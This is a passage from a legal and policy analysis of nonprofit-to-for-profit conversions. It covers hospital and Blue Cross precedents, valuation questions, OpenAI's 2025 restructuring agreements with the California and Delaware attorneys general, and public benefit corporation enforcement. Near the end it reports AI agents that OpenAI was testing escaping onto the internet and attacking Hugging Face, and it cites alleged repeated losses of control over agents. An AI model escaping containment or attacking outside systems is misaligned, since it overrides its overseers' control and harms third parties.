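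The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a worthy use of the money. Like Traynor in the osteopathic college case, they asked only whether the articles authorised the new purpose. Under that rule, directors can't defend a change of purpose by showing that it would do more good.

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 resembled the hospital's, in that a company would have run the laboratory while the nonprofit spent its share of the value on other good causes. But OpenAI's certificate gives it more freedom than the hospital had, because the corporation's stated purpose is to fund AI research, development and distribution, which a grant-making foundation could do without running a laboratory. Grants for health care or education would be harder to fit under that wording, and amending the certificate might not have removed the legal risk. The trustees in the osteopathic case had decided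 to delete the word "osteopathic" from their college's purposes, and Traynor still let the suit against them go ahead.

The hospital case also involved people who had helped a charity for free and later wanted to be paid. The sisters claimed $16 million for past services, and the directors settled by promising pensions to every sister in the order over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The judges threw out the settlement because the sisters had donated their services and expected nothing more. That reasoning poses a problem for Musk's damages expert, who credited him with a share of OpenAI's value partly for his unpaid help.

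When a charity can't continue with its purpose, courts use the doctrine of cy pres, from a Law French phrase meaning "as near as possible", to redirect its assets to a similar purpose. A judge must first find that the original purpose has become impossible or impractical and, in many states, that the donor had a broader charitable aim. A judge can't redirect the money just because it could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a California court refused to let the San Francisco Foundation spend part of Beryl Buck's bequest outside wealthy Marin County, although the foundation argued that poorer places needed it more.

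Regulators who approved insurance conversions borrowed the idea behind cy pres by sending the proceeds to a health foundation, as the nearest substitute for the insurer. They did not generally require proof that the insurer could no longer operate as a charity. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting that strict test. According to Fortune (2024), its board said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. These conditions make its purpose expensive to pursue, but not impossible.

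### Health Net and Blue Cross of California

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of insurer that provides care through a fixed network of doctors and hospitals. In 1991 its managers proposed to turn it into a for-profit company and take control of it. Roger Greaves, the chairman, pointed out that it had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves. He told the Los Angeles Times that, as a nonprofit, it could not raise money from investors to rebuild its reserves (*Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*).

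California required an HMO converting from a charity to a business to give a charitable foundation its fair market value, which Health Net's managers put at $108 million. The 32 managers buying Health Net would pay only $1.5 million of that themselves, and the charity they were buying would pay the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*.

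Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of Consumer Reports, complained that the price was far below what Health Net was worth, and other bids soon supported the complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer* reported offers of $225 million from the hospital company Humana, $200 million from a Los Angeles investor group and $135 million from an insurer.

Health Net became a for-profit business in 1992 in a deal initially worth about $350 million, and later mergers raised that value to more than $1 billion, according to an essay for Grantmakers In Health by staff of a conversion foundation. The managers' first offer was therefore clearly too low. The increase is weaker evidence that regulators also settled for too little, because the mergers added business that Health Net did not have in 1992.

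In 1993, Blue Cross of California put much of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and raised $517 million by selling a minority of the shares to the public. Because the parent remained a nonprofit, it had not formally converted, and the rule about paying a foundation did not obviously apply. OpenAI used a similar structure in 2019, when it moved its staff into OpenAI LP and let investors buy in.

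State regulators pressed for payment anyway. They rejected the insurer's first figure and hired their own consultants, according to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by the health advocacy group Community Catalyst. They eventually required the parent to commit its whole 80 per cent stake in WellPoint to charity, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Two new organisations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and shares worth over $3.2 billion. The attorney general's office also required the Endowment to give away at least another $150 million over three years, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

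Other states got much less. Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, and Nevada's regulators let the assets leave the state without valuing them. Nevada received only $1.5 million, for a children's health foundation, Governing reported. In 1995 Georgia passed a law that helped its plan argue that it owed the public nothing, according to The American Prospect. Consumer groups needed three years and a lawsuit to win an $80 million foundation there, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*. The plans differed in size, but the same principle applied in each state, and much of the difference in what the public received came from how hard regulators and consumer groups pushed.

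### Empire Blue Cross and the state of New York

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield sold affordable health cover to lower- and middle-income New Yorkers. From 1986 to 1995 it lost more than $800 million and about half of its 10 million subscribers. It had taken customers whom commercial insurers could avoid, and had lost its tax exemption and its discount on hospital bills. The legislature later put Empire's competitors under similar rules, but its directors still decided it had to become a for-profit company to survive.

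Empire's directors originally planned to give the whole value of the company to a new charitable foundation. The state's insurance regulator approved the plan in December 1999, even though a statute barred such conversions. The attorney general doubted that the plan was legal, so Empire asked the legislature to change the law. A hospital association and a health workers' union opposed the change. In August 2001 the directors wrote to the governor and legislative leaders, inviting them to decide what should happen to the assets.

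In January 2002, New York's legislature passed a bill on Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield within a day of the governor proposing it. The act classed 95 per cent of Empire's value as a "public asset" for the state and left 5 per cent for a charitable foundation. The state intended to spend most of its share on raises and retention for health workers. Consumers Union's *CU Calls On NY Attorney General & Insurance Commissioner* (2002) called the result a "staggering loss". According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Empire was worth an estimated $1 billion at the time, and the foundation's share about $50 million.

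Consumers Union, several policyholders, and groups representing disabled people, older people and people with multiple sclerosis sued that August, according to Consumers Union's *Groups Blast NY Insurance Department's Approval Of Empire Blue Cross Plan*. New York's highest court dismissed the case in June 2005. By then the state expected up to $4 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2005).

According to the partial dissent in the New York Court of Appeals' *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State*, the majority accepted that some of the plaintiffs had standing, but held that the 2002 act overrode any duty the directors owed to Empire's old purposes. It also held that courts should defer to the directors' business judgment that Empire had to convert to survive. Judge G.B. Smith objected that this left nobody to hold the directors to the mission. The attorney general, who would normally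 have done so, had to defend the state's own statute.

Smith had the better argument about accountability, but the case also shows the limits of the *Queen of Angels* rule. Courts apply that rule against a charity's directors, but a legislature that wants the money may be able to change the rule. That could matter for an AI developer if a state came to depend on the company's taxes or jobs.

### CareFirst in Maryland

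CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the Washington area. In November 2001 it agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself for $1.3 billion to WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California. The companies later raised the price to $1.37 billion in cash. The proceeds would have gone to charitable foundations, and CareFirst argued that the money could pay for clinics and insurance for the poor.

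Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, rejected CareFirst's sale to WellPoint in March 2003 after more than 100 hours of testimony. His report for the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found that the price was too low and that CareFirst had not tried hard to raise it. The auction seemed "designed to end in a tie", which left more time to negotiate jobs, board seats and bonuses. WellPoint's first bid was below that of Trigon, a rival insurer, and CareFirst helped WellPoint catch up but never asked Trigon to raise its bid. The bank that told the board the price was fair would earn most of its $13 million fee only if the sale went through. Under the original terms, top executives would have made $119 million, according to Capital News Service (2003). The companies revised those terms, but Larsen found that the new bonuses still broke state law.

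Larsen's reasoning on the mission is more useful for a case like OpenAI's. CareFirst's Maryland plan had a founding duty to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense", but its board barely discussed what would happen to that duty under a company that answered to shareholders. Larsen wrote that this failure was "alone enough" to find the sale against the public interest. Regulators in the earlier conversions had mostly argued about how much the public should get, but Larsen insisted that directors must also explain why the charity should stop doing its work.

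He also tested the claim that CareFirst needed more capital to compete. His experts concluded that it had enough to invest in its own business and was already spending more than some larger competitors. The only spending it might struggle to fund was on takeovers, and CareFirst already had almost three times the market share of its nearest competitor in Maryland.

WellPoint dropped its bid for CareFirst in April 2003. ThinkAdvisor (2003) credited consumer groups with persuading Larsen that WellPoint's price was too low. Maryland then wrote CareFirst's mission into law, banned any conversion for five years and arranged to replace 12 directors. According to a July 2003 report by the Maryland Insurance Administration, the national Blue Cross association argued that the law gave the state too much control and tried to cancel CareFirst's licence to use the Blue Cross name. It dropped the attempt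 only in a court settlement that softened parts of the law.

| Charity | First proposal | Main objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Angels | Lease the hospital, spend the rent on clinics | Attorney general | Court blocked the change of purpose (1977) |
| Health Net | $108 million to a foundation | Consumers Union, rival bidders | Deal worth about $350 million (1992) |
| Blue Cross of California | A lower figure, which regulators rejected | Regulators, consumer groups | Over $3.2 billion to two foundations (1996) |
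| Empire | All of its value to a foundation | Attorney general, hospitals, a union | 95% to the state, 5% to a foundation (upheld 2005) |
| CareFirst | $1.3 billion sale to WellPoint | Consumer groups | Regulator refused the sale (2003) |

### What is the charity's stake worth?

Valuers usually compare a business with similar publicly traded companies, or with the prices buyers have paid for such companies. They can also forecast its future cash and discount it, since money received later is worth less. In August 2002 Blackstone, the investment firm advising Larsen, used four versions of these methods and valued CareFirst at $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Six months later it settled on a minimum of $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, in part because shares in similar insurers had fallen from about 17 times expected earnings to 13. Independent estimates cited in a Maryland General Assembly note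 were $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion.

These numbers are for a profitable insurer with decades of accounts, and OpenAI is much harder to value. The nonprofit was entitled to profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion, so its claim was worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, and an enormous amount if it built AGI and earned what its founders hoped. A valuer would have to estimate the probability of AGI, which nobody can do reliably.

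OpenAI's nonprofit also controlled the company. Blackstone added 20 to 30 per cent to some of its estimates of CareFirst's value because buyers will pay more for control of a business. But that premium reflects what control is worth to a buyer who wants profit. The public's interest in deciding how and when OpenAI released a dangerous model has no market price, so a fair price for the shares could still leave the public worse off.

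Conflicts of interest make it harder to value a charity's assets fairly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) explained that a charity must sell its assets at fair market value after arm's-length bargaining, which is difficult when the same people act for the buyer and the seller. Health Net's managers acted for both, and Altman ran OpenAI's company while sitting on the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value" for its stake.

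Outside bids are the best check on such promises, and rivals are the most likely bidders. Humana wanted Health Net for its own business, but its offer still showed that the managers' price was too low. Musk's February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI could also have tested the price, whatever his motives, provided he meant to pay. A fake bid is not evidence of value, and OpenAI alleges that this one was fake.

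Whether a foundation is paid in cash or shares can matter as much as the amount. Blue Cross of California's 80 per cent stake was worth about $3 billion in 1996, implying that all of WellPoint was worth nearly $4 billion. Anthem, another insurer, bought WellPoint for $21 billion in 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthem, WellPoint Merger Is Complete*. Part of the increase came from companies WellPoint had acquired in between, but a foundation that took only cash in 1996 would have missed all of it. A foundation that takes shares can also lose money, and its finances then depend on a business it is supposed to be separate from.

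### Laws written for conversions

Disputes over hospitals and insurers led many states to pass special conversion laws, including Maryland's, which Larsen's report applied line by line. Maryland may approve a conversion only if the charity's fair value goes to a public health foundation and none of it goes to directors or officers. Executives may receive nothing for the deal except pay for continued work. The commissioner must also consider whether the board was careful, whether it disclosed conflicts of interest and whether people would lose access to health care. The regulator can hire its own valuers, as Larsen did.

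California's law on nonprofit hospital sales lets the attorney general set conditions on how the hospital operates after the sale. In one decision, the attorney general required a hospital to keep at least 60 psychiatric beds and ten intensive and coronary care beds. After the old Queen of Angels corporation merged with another hospital, Tenet, a for-profit chain, bought the combined business under similar terms, agreeing to build a $4 million emergency room and follow Catholic directives on care, according to California Healthline's *TENET*. The proceeds went to a foundation for health care in the surrounding area.

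These statutes cover hospitals and health insurers. When OpenAI proposed to convert, neither California nor Delaware had a similar law for AI laboratories, so no official had to hold hearings, publish a valuation or explain a decision as Larsen did. The attorneys general had to rely on general charity law and their power to sue.

### Can an endowment replace a laboratory?

In the insurance cases, regulators could at least argue that money would buy some of what the charity had provided. To see how far that was true, Larsen's consultants looked at 14 foundations from Blue Cross conversions. They found that about two-thirds of the foundations' grant money went to organisations that provide health care, typically in short-term grants of less than $50,000. They estimated that a $1 billion endowment would give Maryland $40 million to $47 million a year, enough to extend its Medicaid programme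 to between 17,000 and 32,000 more adults. One of the consultants said foundation money could be a "drop in the bucket" compared with total health spending.

Grants are a poorer substitute for the original mission when the charity is an AI developer. OpenAI's stated purpose was partly about how people would build and share a technology. A foundation can pay for safety research, but its grants can't make a company apply the results, delay a release or publish a model. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have created a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. Under the approach Larsen took to CareFirst, OpenAI's board would have had to explain why that philanthropy was an acceptable substitute.

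OpenAI argued that it needed the money to pursue its mission. Its board said that the change would help the company succeed and leave the nonprofit better equipped for charitable work. This argument is stronger than CareFirst's, because Larsen found that CareFirst didn't need outside capital, while OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that donations could not pay for AGI. A laboratory that can't afford to compete also has little influence over how its rivals build AI. On this view, the nonprofit would have exchanged control of a laboratory that was falling behind for a very large endowment.

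The health foundations offer some support for conversion. The California Wellness Foundation's *Our Story* describes early work on gun violence and teenage pregnancy, which few insurers would have paid for, and the foundation still has $1 billion and awards about $43 million a year. The California Endowment has more than $3 billion three decades after the conversion. But some of the insurers were already doing little that a commercial company would not do when they converted. Empire had lost its tax exemption partly because federal auditors found that it chose its customers much as commercial insurers did. Such a charity gives up little of its mission when it sells, so the endowment is mostly a gain.

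Whether OpenAI was in the same position depends on what the nonprofit's control was worth in practice. The board used that control to remove Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Supporters of the 2024 plan can reasonably say that the nonprofit was selling a power it could hardly use. Critics of the plan can say that this power should have been strengthened, and that a weak board is a bad reason to let the company pay to end its supervision.

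Conditions on the business itself, like those in the hospital cases, would avoid having to choose between the two. They suit a mission that depends on how people do the work, and they can be combined with an endowment. But they are much easier to enforce for a hospital, because an inspector can count 60 psychiatric beds. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a company is developing AI safely, so a safety condition would depend on who had the authority to judge compliance.

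## What did the state attorneys general require of OpenAI?

No law specifically covered the conversion of nonprofit AI laboratories, so attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring under general charity law. In October 2025, each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments negotiated with OpenAI. Neither announced a finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission before then.

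### Two offices and one charity

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ended Bonta's review, cites a supervision statute that covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets in California. So OpenAI's argument against Musk, that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation, would not have helped it much against Bonta.

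To block the deal, either official would have had to sue and persuade a judge, whereas Maryland's insurance commissioner had been able to refuse CareFirst's directly. The threat of a suit was still powerful, since few investors want shares that a court might later cancel. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" and Bonta promised only not to object, though reports often say that the two states approved the restructuring.

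### The reviews and the change of plan

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his investigation had taken a year and a half. So it began around spring 2024, well before OpenAI announced its plan to end nonprofit control. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. The two offices worked together.

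OpenAI had commercial reasons for the plan. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after its board briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

Opponents took their case to the attorneys general because hardly anyone else could sue. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 17 April legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees sent both offices an open letter, Not For Private Gain. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. This answered the claim that OpenAI needed more capital. If the mission were to build AGI, almost any way of raising the money would serve it, but a charity meant to ensure a good outcome might do better to keep control and build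 more slowly.

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain thought this might be a step in the right direction but wanted details, because default PBC law would give the nonprofit much less power than the announcement implied. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

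Jennings's office credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, also describes the attorneys general as blocking the original plan. Their offices had an interest in taking the credit, but only they had both standing to sue over the whole charity and ten years to do so.

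Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit and refused him relator status. Bonta's office was already investigating the plan and had little to gain by joining, since it could reach a settlement without Musk's consent and without lending the state's name to one of OpenAI's competitors. The memorandum provides that it does not determine either party's rights in any other litigation, so OpenAI could not treat Bonta's agreement as a ruling against Musk.

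In September 2025, while the review was under way, Bonta also raised concerns with Altman about children's use of chatbots, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. He said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The agreement he signed a month later commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

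### Who controls the company

A special class of shares, called Class N, gives the Foundation the power to appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds them. Other shareholders can vote some directors out, within limits, but cannot appoint any. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create new shares that carry votes on directors.

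The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material cut in the rights of those shares. But Bonta's successors would have only those three weeks to investigate and decide whether to go to court.

The bigger weakness is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the open letters, said this significantly undermines the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, because the board would be supervising itself. The attorneys general required at least one more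 Foundation-only director within a year. They also required annual training on conflicting duties for everyone who serves on both boards, which may help directors recognise a conflict but doesn't remove it.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's brief removal in 2023 is an obvious but weak counterexample.

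Not For Private Gain gave a more mixed verdict in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), calling the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure, under which the nonprofit managed the business. The campaign also regretted that the new terms do not reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI had once promised this, and Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all.

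### Safety decisions

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against public benefit. Under the October terms, the directors of OpenAI's company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety or security. OpenAI put this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it much stronger than a policy.

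It is hard to tell which decisions the rule covers. The release date of a new model, for example, is both a safety question and a commercial one. Lobbying against a safety law would probably fall outside the rule, and Not For Private Gain criticised the agreements for leaving lobbying out.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most concrete power. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. The chair, currently Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

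The public cannot tell how far this right extends, because the memorandum defines it by reference to "current practice" and to a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed in September 2024 but has not published. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, so it should know what the committee can veto.

OpenAI also agreed to keep publishing its 2018 charter and to use the charter's principles in carrying out the mission. The charter contains an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter one of the key concessions, according to Not For Private Gain. But the promise is not in the company's certificate, and the campaigners concluded that it is not legally binding.

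### The Foundation's share

Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement contains a figure for what the Foundation received. According to OpenAI, it received a 26 per cent stake, then worth $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would require growth of about 17 per cent a year, to roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring.

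The Foundation's percentage has since fallen because OpenAI has issued new shares to others. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. At the $852 billion valuation from around the time of the verdict, 26 per cent would have been worth about $220 billion. The Foundation's share was therefore probably somewhat below a quarter, though both figures are approximate.

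The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake should be compared with what it gave up. Before the restructuring, it reportedly held about 2 per cent of the equity, along with the right to profits above the caps and control of the company. The stake looks very low next to what California required of nonprofit health insurers, which had to hand over their full market value when they became for-profit companies. But those insurers had no outside owners, while OpenAI had accepted billions of dollars from investors who had valid claims on its profits.

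Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps had limited investors to $250 billion in total, that the nonprofit would have received everything after that, and that the warrant is worth nothing. If the company eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion under the old terms and $78 billion with a 26 per cent share. The two would be equal at a payout of about $338 billion. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $750 billion under the old terms and only $260 billion under the new ones. The real caps were higher than $250 billion and some rose every year, so the actual break-even payout is higher, perhaps much higher.

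The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for more money if OpenAI did less well. OpenAI defends this partly by pointing to the warrant, which restores some of what the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI described the Foundation as positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". The Foundation can also start spending now, whereas under the old terms it might have waited decades. It has promised $25 billion for work on disease and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

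The critics reply that the caps were meant for the case where OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company before it. Not For Private Gain would have accepted the new stake if it matched the expected value of the old rights, calculated from the forecasts OpenAI showed its investors, but OpenAI has published neither those forecasts nor the full terms of the caps. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both offices to reject a $100 billion stake and argued that the whole enterprise had operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

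Weissman estimated in autumn 2024 that control of OpenAI alone was worth at least $30 billion, The Markup (2025) reported. That was about 19 per cent of OpenAI's value at the time, close to the 20 to 30 per cent that Blackstone added to some of its estimates for CareFirst. In January 2025 the stake under discussion for the nonprofit was also about $30 billion, so on Weissman's estimate it would have paid for control and nothing else. The final deal was better because the Foundation received over four times as much and kept part of its control.

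The fairness of the price remains unproven. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit when he agreed not to object. Moelis advised Jennings, who said that fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three priorities. But neither office published a valuation that outsiders could check, whereas Maryland's commissioner did so for CareFirst.

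The Foundation is supposed to halt unsafe releases, but its warrant becomes valuable only if the company grows very fast. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the safety committee. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive, but the warrant's incentive is stronger because it has a deadline.

### How each term could be enforced

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. Only the two parties can enforce it, so former employees, users and rival companies cannot. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what to order. Either attorney general can also sue the Foundation's directors under charity law for neglecting their duty to the mission, for instance by ignoring a dangerous release.

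| Term | How an office could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | Read the certificate | The same people sit on both boards |
| Second Foundation-only director within a year | Look at the boards | None |
| Annual public report on the mission | See whether it appears | OpenAI decides what to put in it |
| Meetings with the state, twice a year with the Foundation and quarterly with the company | Keep a calendar | OpenAI supplies the information |
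| 21 days' notice of major changes | Compare dates | Notice is not a veto |
| Majority of independent company directors | Examine their business ties | The board judges its own independence |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Obtain minutes and internal messages | Proving why directors acted |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Read the unpublished contract | The committee may choose not to act |
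| Fair treatment of the nonprofit | Recheck OpenAI's figures | Hard to undo after investors have bought shares |

The easiest terms to enforce are mostly procedural, and a company could meet all of them while neglecting safety. To enforce the rule on safety decisions, a state would have to show that directors had considered profit, and directors rarely write that down. Brockman's private notes about the nonprofit became public only because Musk's suit forced OpenAI to hand them over.

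The memorandum also gives the state only limited help from outside experts. The Foundation must pay for them when Bonta's office reviews a change that requires 21 days' notice, such as a sale of the company, but it has no similar duty to pay for experts who could assess whether a model is safe.

Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Critics quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* still saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions.

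### The first year

OpenAI met the agreement's clearest deadline about six weeks early. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second director without a seat on the company's board. That left nine of its 11 directors serving on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the agreement's first year. The *Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares, about two months after the agreement.

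Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that the safety committee does something. He said that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This weakens the claim that the Foundation's control is only nominal. But he did not say which models were involved or why, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September 2026 that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that made safety the Foundation's main remaining power.

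The October terms faced their most serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account shows that OpenAI had warnings. On 27 June its staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. The terms cover safety decisions like these, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them beforehand.

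In response, Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Jennings also served a subpoena, a year after her review ended, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company.

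The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, failed to follow its own policies and gave investigators little more than public information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said that the July attack did not affect its customers' data, and that it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. No court has ruled on the allegations.

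The suit's main claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. These let Bonta argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public without having to prove what its directors were thinking or the limits of its mission. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Because the Foundation is a defendant, part of any penalty could come out of the charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect. If he wins, a judge could impose safety duties more specific than anything in the 2025 agreement.

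Neither office seems to have taken a public position on OpenAI's plan to go public. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). Days later, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating it over user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Ten attorneys general also asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing (*OpenAI Report Card*).

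Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a stock market listing. Under the 2025 terms, the states have a say mainly if those powers change. California must receive notice before the Foundation accepts a weaker position, and Delaware must receive notice of any significant change in corporate governance, which a listing might well involve. OpenAI doesn't appear to need either state's permission to sell ordinary shares if it leaves the Class N shares as they are.

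## Who can enforce the mission of a public benefit corporation?

Bonta and Jennings could bargain over OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company. No charity controls most public benefit corporations, so an attorney general has no charitable assets to protect. Their missions depend on a few short sections of Delaware's corporations statute and any controls their founders added. The main example in AI is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It has always been a for-profit company, but it created a trust to protect its mission.

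### The duty to balance

Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests. A board that accepts a little more risk for a lot more revenue therefore hasn't obviously broken the law, though one that never considered the risk probably has.

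The duty makes the clearest difference when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him with the platform. Directors of a PBC could have refused. In this respect, the law's main effect is to give directors more freedom from shareholders, and it does less to hold them to the public's interests.

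Section 365 also protects the directors' judgement. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions are that bad, so a plaintiff will usually have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or didn't inform themselves. Owning the company's shares is not a conflict in itself. Anthropic's co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and each had a stake worth about $20 billion at the price in Anthropic's stock market listing.

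Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not treated as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest. A shareholder who won would therefore usually get an order blocking a decision or requiring the board to reconsider it, but no money from the directors.

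The people the mission is meant to help have no claim to enforce it, because the statute says directors owe no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit. Every two years the company must give shareholders a statement of its progress, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the company need not publish the statement.

### The threshold for suing

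Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Investors last valued OpenAI at $852 billion, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The company is seeking new money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic is already listed, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put its value at $1.5 trillion.

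| Company | Value | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private | $852 billion | 2%, or about $17 billion |
| OpenAI, private, at its target | $1.25 trillion | 2%, or $25 billion |
| OpenAI, once listed | Over $100 million | $2 million |
| Anthropic, listed | $1.5 trillion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 |

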